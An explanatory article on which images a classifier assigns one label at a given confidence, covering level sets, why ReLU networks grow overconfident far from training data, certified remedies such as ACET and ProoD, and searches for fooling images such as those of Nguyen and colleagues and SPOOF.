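# Which images an image classifier assigns to one class with equal confidence, and why the full set is hard to describe

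## The set of images that share a label and a confidence

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label from a fixed list, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable weights that engineers fit to a large collection of labelled photographs. Researchers often use ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, such as "goose", "Scottish terrier" and "cleaver".

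Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a goose "goose" with a confidence of 0.99. It also returns a label and a confidence for every other grid of numbers of the right size, whether the grid holds a photograph, a drawing, television static or plain black. We cannot infer from the one photograph which other grids would also be labeled "goose" at 0.99, and they need not all show geese. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) includes an image that looks to people like a Scottish terrier but that a standard network labels "goose" with very high confidence. Research on the full set of images that share a label and a confidence covers how to find them, how to estimate their number, and how fully they can be described.

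### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier for N classes first computes N raw scores from the pixels, one for each class. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The last step, the softmax function, turns the logits z₁, …, z_N into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_N))

The resulting probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In the usual convention, which *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) follows, the predicted label is the class with the largest probability, and the confidence is that probability. For example, with three classes and logits of 8, 3 and 1, the leading class gets 1/(1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁷), or about 0.992. Logits of 108, 103 and 101 give the same result because only the differences between logits matter. Two images can therefore produce quite different logits and still have the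 same confidence.

A classifier's confidence can be read as its probability of being right only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8. Many classifiers are not well calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared networks of different generations on ImageNet. Earlier studies had found designs such as ResNet overconfident, but the newer ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on images like those they were trained on. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but less well calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.094 against 0.038.

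Newer networks could still be overconfident on some kinds of image. Calibration is an average over a test collection, usually of photographs. A network could be perfectly calibrated on these photographs and still output 0.99 for a square of static, because the test contains no static.

### Level sets and superlevel sets

The input space X contains all images of the size that the classifier accepts. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm*, write it as the set of all lists of D whole numbers within the range of pixel values, and they stress that it includes images in which people recognise nothing. If f_j(x) is the probability that classifier f assigns to class j for image x, then, in the notation of Balasubramanian and colleagues with the subscript f left out:

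L(p, j) = { x in X : f_j(x) = p }

L⁺(p, j) = { x in X : f_j(x) ≥ p }

The level set L(p, j) contains all images for which the classifier gives class j a confidence of exactly p. The superlevel set L⁺(p, j) contains all images for which that confidence is at least p. The goose photograph belongs to L(0.99, goose), and the goal is to identify the other images in that set.

Mathematicians use both terms for any real-valued function. *Universal Approximation Constraints of Narrow ResNets* (2026) defines the boundary between two classes as a level set. This literature also uses "preimage" for the set of inputs that a function sends to a chosen set of outputs. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) applies the word to the inputs whose output is at or below some level, which form a superlevel set of the function with its sign reversed.

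When p is above one half, every image in L(p, j) also has the label j, because no other class can have a probability that high. When p is below one half, the label can differ, so an image in L(0.3, goose) may well have the label "black swan". The definition also does not specify how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. If "goose" has probability 0.99, the remaining 0.01 can be divided among the other 999 classes in any proportion.

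*Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (Booth, Shah and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter definition, which requires the entire list of probabilities to match a given list and the images to come from a stated data distribution. If pixel values can vary continuously, the set of images that match a target exactly has measure zero in general, so random draws practically never land in it. The paper's sampling method therefore accepts images whose probabilities are close to the target. Superlevel sets, which contain every image whose confidence is at least some threshold, usually have positive measure and so avoid this problem.

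### Fooling images, adversarial examples and unfamiliar photographs

Images that get a confident wrong label include adversarial examples and fooling images. An adversarial example is a natural image changed so slightly that people see no difference, although the classifier's label changes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced the term "fooling image" for an image that people cannot recognise but that a network assigns to a familiar class with near certainty. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, also produced fooling images for the more recent ResNet-50, a convolutional network of 50 layers, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. They consider this failure worse in some respects than the adversarial one, because the image is close to empty and never contained a real object for the classifier to misidentify.

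An image can also fall outside a classifier's scope without being designed to mislead it. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) gives the example of a network for everyday objects that may label a scan of a liver "aeroplane" with 100% confidence. The network has no label for livers, and its softmax probabilities must add up to 1 over the labels it has.

The names refer to where an image came from, and images of every origin can lie in the same superlevel set. One image can even fit two descriptions. Relative to the photograph of the terrier, the terrier-like "goose" is an adversarial example, since people still see a terrier but the label has changed. Relative to the goose, it is a distant member of the goose's own level set. Balasubramanian and colleagues treat the two kinds of change as complementary, because an adversarial change alters the output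 but not what people see, and a confidence-preserving change does the reverse.

### How many images there are

A standard ImageNet classifier accepts images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Each number has 256 possible values, so the input space contains 256^150,528 images, or about 10^362,507. A machine that classified a billion billion images per second would have finished fewer than 10^36 of them since the beginning of the universe. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers often use for tests, has greyscale images of only 28 by 28 pixels, but there are still about 10^1,888 possible images of that size.

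The number of possible answers is tiny by comparison. Computers commonly store a confidence as a 32-bit floating-point number, and the blog post *floating points between zero and one* counts 1,065,353,216 such numbers from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With 1,000 labels this makes about 10^12 pairs of a label and a confidence. The pigeonhole principle now applies: if one sorts a collection into boxes, at least one box must hold the average number or more. Some pair of label and confidence must therefore belong to more than 10^362,495 images. (Fewer pairs can actually occur, because the largest of 1,000 probabilities cannot be below 0.001, but that only raises the average.)

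The argument uses no fact about neural networks. It holds for any rule that assigns one of 1,000 labels and a 32-bit number to every image, including a rule that never makes a mistake, so the result alone doesn't show that a classifier is flawed. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise remark that the existence of level sets is "not very significant in itself".

The counting argument shows that many images share some pair of label and confidence, but it doesn't identify the pair. It could be "goose" at 0.99 or another label at 0.04. A pair chosen in advance may have very few images or none, and the argument is consistent with L(0.99, goose) containing only pictures of geese.

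It is also unknown whether the images in the crowded group look alike. They cannot all be close copies of one photograph. If each of the 150,528 numbers can change by up to 10 steps in either direction, a photograph has at most 21^150,528 such copies, about 10^199,031, far too few to fill the group. But the images in the group could all be random noise, which makes up nearly all of the input space. People cannot tell two frames of noise apart, even though the frames differ at nearly every pixel. One has to examine a particular network to learn which images share a label and a confidence in it.

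### A classifier with two pixels

A very small classifier makes it possible to see a whole level set at once. Let an image consist of two pixels, x₁ on the left and x₂ on the right, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The input space is then a square. The labels are "edge" and "flat", and the confidence in "edge" is

f(x₁, x₂) = sigmoid(20(|x₁ − x₂| − 0.5)), where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

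With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of t, where t is the difference between the two logits. A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value, because |x₁ − x₂| = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The image (0.9, 0.1) is bright on the left and dark on the right. Its pixels differ by 0.8, so t = 20 × 0.3 = 6 and the confidence is 0.9975. The mirror image (0.1, 0.9) gets the same confidence, as does every other image whose pixels differ by exactly 0.8. Together these images make up the complete level set, which consists of two separate line segments, one from (0.8, 0) to (1, 0.2) and the other from (0, 0.8) to (0.2, 1).

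The superlevel set for a threshold p contains the images with confidence of at least p, and it forms two triangles in opposite corners of the square. The two pixels in each of these images differ by at least d = 0.5 + ln(p/(1 − p))/20, and the triangles have a combined area of (1 − d)².

| Confidence in "edge" of at least | Difference between the pixels of at least | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
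| 0.5 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 15.2% |
| 0.99 | 0.73 | 7.3% |
| 0.9975 | 0.80 | 4.0% |

The straight line from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) passes through the uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5), where the confidence in "edge" is about 0.00005. The line therefore leaves the superlevel set at 0.5 even though both endpoints are in it, so the set is not convex. It is also not connected, because every path from one triangle to the other passes through images that the classifier labels "flat". *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* allows for non-convex and disconnected sets with any kind of function.

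If each pixel has 256 brightness steps, as in ordinary image files, the square becomes a grid of 65,536 images, and exactly 104 of them have the confidence 0.9975. The pixels can differ by 0 to 255 steps, which allows 256 confidence values and an average of 256 images for each. By the pigeonhole argument, at least one value must be shared by 256 or more images. The largest group has 510 images, whose pixels differ by a single step. These images are almost uniform grey, and the classifier labels them "flat" with a confidence of 0.99995. The "edge" group at 0.9975 is smaller than average.

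### Finding a member, measuring the set, describing the set

Finding a member of a set like this, measuring the set and describing it are separate problems. Researchers in formal verification, who try to prove statements about what a network can output, have a name for each. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes DNN-Verification, the problem of deciding whether at least one input in a given region leads to an output of a given kind; #DNN-Verification, the problem of counting such inputs; and AllDNN-Verification, the problem of returning the whole set. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives an exact counting method, which repeatedly halves the input space until every piece lies wholly inside or wholly outside the set.

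One member of the set is little help in estimating the set's size. Marzari and colleagues note that a safety check can label two networks "unsafe" even though one fails only in a small area around the input the check found and the other fails in many widespread areas. The size of the set does not determine where its images lie, either. Someone who knows only that 4% of the two-pixel square reaches 0.9975 cannot tell whether those images lie in two corners or in a disc in the middle. But the size can be calculated from a full description of the set. In one of Marzari and colleagues' examples, with two inputs between 0 and 1, the full set consists of two rectangles, [0.5, 1] × [0, 1] and [0, 0.24] × [0, 0.49], whose areas add up to about 0.62.

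The images a search finds depend on its method. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) treats finding the images that produce given class probabilities as an inverse problem. In earlier work, two of the team had used methods that relied on the training images and obtained pictures close to the training digits. Starting from random images instead, the team obtained pictures that looked like static, to which MNIST classifiers gave a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. One of these classifiers was 99.8% accurate on real digits. Someone who had seen only the earlier pictures could easily have concluded that the classes contained only digits.

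Measurement, unlike search, requires a reference distribution, which specifies how likely each image is to come up. If all points of the two-pixel square are equally likely, a quarter of them reach 0.5. If x₂ instead always lies within 0.1 of x₁, as neighbouring pixels in a smooth part of a photograph might, the share that reaches 0.5 is zero, although the classifier and its superlevel set are the same.

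It is less clear what would count as a description. A complete list would qualify, but nobody could store or read 10^362,495 entries. The network's weights also qualify in a sense, since they determine the set completely, and running the network once shows whether a given image belongs to it. But a person cannot tell from the weights what the members look like without running the network. For the two-pixel classifier, a person can tell from the sentence "the pixels differ by at least 0.8", which can be written because the formula fits on one line. Nobody has produced a comparable sentence for the images that ResNet-50 labels "goose".

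## Why confidence can stay high far from the training images

A classifier can label an image of static "goose" with 0.99 confidence without any error in its calculation, because softmax only divides probability among the known classes. It does not measure how likely such an image is to occur.

### Two different probabilities

Bayes' rule relates the two quantities:

p(class | image) = p(image | class) × p(class) / p(image)

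The left-hand side is the probability of the class given the image. On the right, p(image | class) is the probability of drawing this image from pictures of the class, p(class) is the share of all pictures that belong to the class, and p(image) is the probability of drawing this image from all pictures. A softmax classifier estimates the left-hand side directly, without computing p(image).

Suppose there are two equally common classes, goose and terrier, and a particular frame of static has a probability of 10^−300,000 among goose pictures and 10^−300,003 among terrier pictures. Then p(goose | static) is 1/(1 + 0.001), or about 0.999, even though p(static) is only about 5 × 10^−300,001. The confidence depends only on the ratio of the two class probabilities for the image, which is 1,000 here. This corresponds to a logit difference of ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

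Any single photograph also has a tiny probability, because so many photographs are possible, but the static is far less likely. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) trained one network only to estimate the probability of ImageNet photographs. It averaged 2.59 bits for each of the 150,528 numbers in an image, which gives a typical photograph a probability of about 10^−117,000.

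High confidence on static is consistent with Bayes' rule but doesn't follow from it. Standard training uses only labelled photographs, so the confidence on other images depends on whatever logits the network happens to produce for them. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the leading class a confidence of e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.665. Multiplying those logits by ten keeps the classes in the same order but raises the confidence to 0.99995. If the logits grow as an input moves away from the photographs, the confidence will usually grow too.

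### The theorem on ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, each unit outputs zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise. This divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for almost every input x, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100% as one multiplies x by an ever larger number α, provided that no two logits have the same weights within any region.

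In region r, the logits are V_r x + a_r, where the matrix V_r has one row for each class. If no V_r has two identical rows, then for almost every x there is a class k whose probability at αx tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof follows the ray from the origin through x. Linear regions are convex, so a ray that has left a region cannot return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good. There the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of the matrix, so it changes at a constant rate as α grows. If the rows differ, then for almost every x one class has the highest rate, and its lead over every other class grows without limit. Its probability is

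p_k(αx) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_l − v_k)·x + a_l − a_k)), with the sum over all other classes l.

Every exponent tends to minus infinity, so the probability tends to 1.

The two-pixel "edge" classifier meets the theorem's condition. It labels the image (0.6, 0.4) "flat" with a confidence of 0.9975. Multiplying the image by 5 gives (3, 2), which the classifier labels "edge" with a confidence of 0.99995. Multiplying by 10 instead brings the confidence in "edge" within 10^−13 of 1. The theorem holds for "almost every" image, and uniform greys are among the exceptions. The image (0.5, 0.5) stays "flat" at 0.99995 whatever the factor.

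Hein and colleagues consider their condition very weak, because a normally trained network is unlikely to have two identical rows unless its output is constant. They also note that dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature", a common way to correct overconfidence, cannot remove the effect, because the leading logit's margin over the others still grows without limit, only more slowly.

The softmax function alone does not force this outcome. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which build each logit from bumps centred on the training images:

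f_k(x) = Σ α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from all the training images x_l, every bump is close to zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each of the K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Whether softmax gives high or low confidence far from the training images therefore depends on the kind of logits it is applied to.

### Pixel values have a maximum

Pixel brightness cannot exceed 1, so no image file can hold a pixel of brightness 3. The image (0.6, 0.4) can be scaled up only to (1, 0.67), which the classifier still labels "flat". Hein and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded input space, whereas every pixel value in an image lies between 0 and 1. Their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

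They tested how much of the effect remains inside the box. For each network, they took 10,000 frames of uniform noise and found the smallest factor by which multiplying the pixel values raised the confidence to 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then moved the brightened frames back into the box. For networks trained on each of four collections, at least 98.7% of these frames still had a confidence above 95%. If each value above 1 is set to 1, a factor of 8.1 turns about two-thirds of the pixels pure white, so the results are valid images that look like white paper with coloured specks.

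The CIFAR-10 network was fairly confident even without the brightening, averaging 0.825 on blurred noise compared with 0.949 on its test photographs. These are measurements of particular networks from 2018, and the theorem doesn't explain them.

Some networks also fall outside the theorem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, point out that layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values for each input, keeps the logits bounded, so the confidence cannot tend to 1. It can still be very high, since a logit lead of 12 over each of 999 other classes gives a confidence of 0.994. Gupta and colleagues made fooling images for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, even though vision transformers normally use layer normalisation.

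### Training for low confidence on noise

Engineers can add noise to the training data and penalise confident answers on it. Hein and colleagues tried this in a simple form, CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation), and a stronger form, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training). ACET minimises

average of L(y_i, f(x_i)) + λ × average of max ln p_l(u)

The first term is the usual classification loss on labelled images. The second takes a noise image Z and penalises the highest log-probability that the classifier gives to any class l on any image u whose pixel values are all within 0.3 of Z's. A 40-step search approximates this maximum. CEDA penalises confidence only at Z itself. The team made half the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and half from random values, then blurred both kinds. Retraining on fooling images is a related remedy, but someone has to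 find those images first.

The average confidence of the CIFAR-10 networks was as follows:

| Images | Standard training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| Photographs of house numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

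With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 0.1. CEDA reached it on noise, but a 200-step search of nearby images brought the confidence back up to 0.985. With ACET, confidence stayed low under the same search, and the error rate on real photographs was no worse than with standard training (8.44% against 8.87%). ACET made no difference to confidence on the CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training images than noise does.

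ACET doesn't guarantee low confidence far from the training images, because the network is still a ReLU network and the theorem still holds. With ACET, noise images reached 99.9% confidence when brightened by a median factor of 45.3, compared with 8.1 without it. For CIFAR-100 networks, the factor was 9.9 with or without ACET.

The protection also depends on the kind of search used in training. In *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, Meinke and Hein (2019) searched large regions of a different shape around uniform noise. For ACET networks trained on noise, they found an image with higher confidence than the median test photograph in 64.5% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 95.5% on SVHN. When ACET training started from a large collection of small web photographs instead of noise, the figures fell to 0% and 3%.

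Attacks that started from real photographs were more effective. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained ACET on CIFAR-10 and changed each pixel value in SVHN photographs by at most 0.01. The AUC is how often a test photograph gets higher confidence than an unrelated one, and 50% is chance. These changes lowered it from 99.3% to at most 4.6%.

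### An added class that wins far away

One could add a "none of these" class and train it on unrelated pictures. In an ordinary ReLU network the new logit is linear in the outer regions like all the others, so another class may still overtake it. Rashid and colleagues give the new class a logit that grows faster. If G(x) is the list of values that the network feeds into its last layer, the old logits are w_c·G(x) + b_c, and the new one is

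z_new = w_new · G(x)² + b_new

with every value of G(x) squared and every weight in w_new positive. When G(x) grows, the squares eventually outweigh any linear formula. Rashid and colleagues prove that none of the original classes can then have a probability that tends to 1 along any ray. For ReLU networks, under a condition on the rows like that of Hein and colleagues, they also prove that the new class wins far out along almost every ray.

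In their experiments, "far-away" inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. They set a threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs and counted how many far-away inputs also passed. With standard training, all of them passed. With an ordinary extra class, 20% passed on average over five runs, with large differences between runs, and with the squared logit none did. Among valid images (unrelated photographs and noise), 51.1% passed with standard training, 5.7% with the ordinary extra class and 6.0% with the squared logit. Squaring made a large difference outside the box but little inside it, where most of the reduction probably came from training the extra class on 300,000 unrelated images.

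The two-pixel classifier shows the limit of the guarantee. Let d be the difference between the two pixels, so that the logits are 20d − 10 for "edge" and 0 for "flat", and add a class with the logit d² − 20. (These weights are chosen by hand; training might find better ones.) The new class overtakes "edge" when d exceeds about 20.5. Within the square of real images, d is at most 1, and at d = 1 the logits are 10 for "edge" and −19 for the new class. The proof still holds, but the confidence on every two-pixel image is practically the same as before.

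Bayesian methods, which average predictions over many plausible settings of the weights, also limit confidence far from the training images. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that averaging over only the last layer's weights is enough to do this for two classes, and gives experimental evidence for more classes. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) notes that the confidence then levels off at a constant below 1, but not necessarily near one half.

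### Modelling the images of each class

A generative classifier estimates p(image | class) for each class and applies Bayes' rule, so it also yields the missing p(image). Mackowiak and colleagues built one for ImageNet from an invertible network f, which turns every image into a point z = f(x) without losing information. Each class y has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution of such points around its own centre μ_y:

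p(x | y) = N(f(x); μ_y, 1) × |det J|

J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant corrects for how f stretches or squeezes space. The setting β controls how strongly training favours correct labels over an accurate model of the images. The last column of the table gives the AUC for telling corrupted ImageNet photographs from untouched ones by their estimated probability.

| Model | Accuracy | Bits per value (lower is better) | AUC on corrupted photographs |
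|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, no classification | – | 2.59 | 77.5% |
| β = 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 | 67.9% |
| β = 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 | 73.6% |
| β = 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 | 55.8% |
| β = ∞ | 76.3% | 47.01 | 44.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – | – |

The best classifiers in this family are therefore the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. The averages also hide failures. At β = 2 the AUC was 94.8% for added static but 30.9% for added snow, so snowy pictures tended to score as more typical than untouched ones. Mackowiak and colleagues report that earlier studies had found unnaturally high probabilities for unrelated images under such models, so their test rejected images that scored too high as well as too low. Adversarial changes still succeeded, though they had to be roughly twice as large as for ResNet-50.

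A generative classifier's class confidences also sum to 1. Suppose two equally common classes are normally distributed along a line, with centres at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A point at 1 gets a confidence of 0.88 for the class centred there. A point at 10 gets 0.999999998 for the same class, although its probability density is about 4 × 10^17 times lower. Excluding such a point requires a separate threshold on p(image), and there is no proof that the network's estimate of p(image) will be low for every image that shows no known object.

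### Certificates for images inside the box

Meinke and Hein obtained a proof by using a much simpler model of the images. Their classifier, CCU, combines an ordinary network's answer p(y | x, in) with two densities, one for images like the training data ("in") and one for other images ("out"). With M classes, the probability of class y is

p(y | x) = [p(y | x, in) p(x | in) + (λ/M) p(x | out)] / [p(x | in) + λ p(x | out)]

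where λ is the assumed ratio of other images to familiar ones. Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps, and the "out" bumps are always wider. Far from the training data the narrow bumps fade faster, so the second term dominates and every class gets a probability near 1/M. The theorem gives an explicit distance at which this happens.

A companion result bounds the confidence over a whole ball of inputs, including valid images. For each of 200 noise images per dataset, Meinke and Hein computed the largest ball in which the confidence of CCU could not exceed 1.1/M, or 11% with ten classes. For standard networks, a search of each ball always found a valid image with higher confidence than the median test photograph. None of the balls contained a training or test image. The drawback of CCU was small, though it also gave 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs a confidence below 11%.

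The Gaussian bumps are too crude to give guarantees close to real photographs. Meinke and colleagues replaced them with a small second network that estimates p(in | x), the probability that x resembles the training images. The confidence of the combined classifier, ProoD, can never exceed

1/K + (1 − 1/K) × p(in | x), where K is the number of classes.

An upper limit on p(in | x) around an image therefore limits the confidence there. With ten classes and a limit of 0.2, no image in that neighbourhood can have a confidence above 0.28. The second network's last-layer weights are all negative, so in practice the confidence also tends to 1/K along almost every ray. The proof needs a condition on the ray, and the team searched for directions that violate it but found none.

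ProoD was 94.99% accurate on CIFAR-10, against 95.01% for a standard network. For SVHN photographs with changes of up to 0.01 per value, its guaranteed AUC was 53.3%, while attacks reduced the standard network's AUC to 0.3%. On larger photographs of animals, with aircraft as the unrelated pictures, ProoD's guaranteed AUC was 67.4%. The guaranteed figures are modest, but they hold against every possible change of that size.

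Each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image. A neighbourhood with a radius of 0.01 is a cube with sides of 0.02, and filling the space of 224-by-224 colour images would take about 10^255,743 such cubes. The certificates also could not all be favourable, because the classifier must remain confident on real photographs.

Newer theorems about confidence far from the data are hard to find, and recent papers address other problems. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) computes a distance from the softmax output and answers "unknown" when it exceeds a threshold. The method worked in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. But an image of static with a confidence of 0.9999 can have almost the same softmax output as a clear photograph, and no rule that uses only that output can then tell them apart. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares confidence with distances between a network's internal features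 and certifies error rates for the predictions that a CIFAR-10 classifier accepts. Its certificates assume that new images come from the same population as the calibration images, so they do not extend to shifted data.

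## Searching for unrecognisable images that a classifier is sure about

A certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one image, so researchers search elsewhere to see what other images the classifier is confident about. A search starts from an image, changes it, and keeps the changes that raise the classifier's confidence in a chosen class. The researchers choose the starting image and the encoding, which is the list of numbers the search may change. These numbers can be pixel values or the settings of a program that draws the picture.

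### Evolved pixels and evolved patterns

Nguyen and colleagues ran the best-known early searches in 2014 on two networks. LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, had an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, ranked the wrong label first for 42.6% of photographs. The team used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes candidate images at random and discards the poorer ones. Their version stored the best image so far for every class. At each step it made an altered copy of a stored image and ran the network on it. The new image replaced the stored image for any class in which it scored higher.

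In the direct encoding, the algorithm started from random noise and altered the pixel values. Each value initially had a 10% chance of changing at each step, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations.

The other encoding was a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes the position of a pixel and returns its colour. The algorithm evolved this network instead of the pixels. Images from a CPPN tend to be regular. For example, a unit that applies a bell curve to the horizontal position makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and a unit that applies a sine to the vertical position repeats a pattern from top to bottom. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had already bred CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's first label for these was often close to the name people had given them. The encoding could therefore produce pictures that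 both people and AlexNet recognised, which is what Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to get.

They mostly got images that people could not recognise, with these confidences:

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

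For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 60.3% on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. A typical CPPN image therefore scored about as high as a photograph that AlexNet labelled correctly. The pixel search did much worse on AlexNet, but still found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

The CPPN images tended to contain features of the class the network assigned them. Those that LeNet labelled "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled "2" tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. AlexNet's "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and its "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Many images repeated one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the confidence a little. The team concluded that such networks learn small and medium-sized features more than an object's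 overall structure, since a network that had learned the structure should give a fox with many pairs of ears a lower score than a fox with one pair. This conclusion rests on a limited number of edited images, but it explains why an image with no object in it can score so well. The image only needs features that distinguish one class from the other 999.

The CPPN search had trouble finding images that AlexNet confidently classified as dogs or cats. Nguyen and colleagues offered two possible explanations. ImageNet has many classes of dogs and cats, so AlexNet was trained on more pictures of these animals and may have learned them better. Softmax also divides confidence among the classes, so an image has to score high for one breed of spaniel and low for all the similar breeds.

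The team also tried gradient ascent, which uses the network's weights to calculate how to change each pixel to raise the confidence fastest. They started from the average ImageNet image with a little random noise added and continued until the confidence reached 99.99%. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable and looked different from both kinds of evolved image. Shrinking the pixel values slightly towards the average at every step made some features of the class easier to see but lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. When the team also applied stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%. Different initial noise produced different final images.

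### Whether other networks agree

An image might score high only because of an accident of one network's weights. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images on one network and classified them with another. For two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random initial weights, the second network gave the same label to 64.4% of the images on average. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the figures were 20.7% in one direction and 17.3% in the other. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%.

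Both networks of the same design gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the ImageNet images, presumably in part because many had not reached 99% on the first network either. Among the images with matching labels, 96.6% scored higher on the network that had guided the search. The superlevel sets of two networks therefore overlap, but a search guided by one network also finds images that only that network classifies with high confidence.

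The search still worked for some classes when several networks had to agree. The team evolved images against the average confidence of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet. After 4,000 generations, the images reached an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. CaffeNet is a close variant of AlexNet, so the test covered closer to two designs than three.

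### Retraining on the images found

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding fooling images to the training data under a new label, using CPPN images for both datasets. For MNIST they repeated this until they had 15 networks, each new one trained on images that had fooled its predecessors. The networks' median confidence in newly evolved images rose and fell without any lasting decline. It was 97.4% for the second network, 72.5% for the fourth and 99.2% for the fifteenth, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set by then.

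Retraining worked better on ImageNet. The team added 9,000 CPPN images as a new class, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has, and the median confidence of newly evolved CPPN images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Without that imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the new class, although it had not been trained on images like them, so it had apparently learned what CPPN images look like in general. The team did not report a search with another encoding on the retrained network, so it is unclear whether the result extends to other kinds of images.

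Rashid and colleagues' squared logit would not solve this problem, because its guarantee applies only to inputs far outside the range of real pixel values.

### A hill climb from a black canvas

These experiments used networks that are now more than ten years old. The most direct update is SPOOF, a search method from December 2025. *SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a simple hill climb on a single image that needs only the classifier's output, not gradients. It starts from a black canvas, randomly changes one pixel at a time, and keeps a change only if the confidence in the target class rises. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki had already made fooling images with few changed pixels in 2023, but mainly for smaller classifiers.

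The developers of SPOOF first repeated the two evolutionary searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, with the original budget and with an extended one. They then ran the hill climb for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It reached a median confidence of 98.0% on ResNet-50 after changing 1.25% of the pixels, or about 630 of 50,176. On ViT-B/16 it reached 99.6% with 3.62% of the pixels changed. The mean confidences over the 1,000 classes were:

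| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 76.7% | 50.4% | 69.1% |
| CPPN, extended budget | 91.4% | 72.8% | 87.2% |
| Pixels, original budget | 37.8% | 35.0% | 93.5% |
| Pixels, extended budget | 93.8% | 71.5% | 99.1% |
| Hill climb from black | 75.4% | 79.5% | 99.4% |

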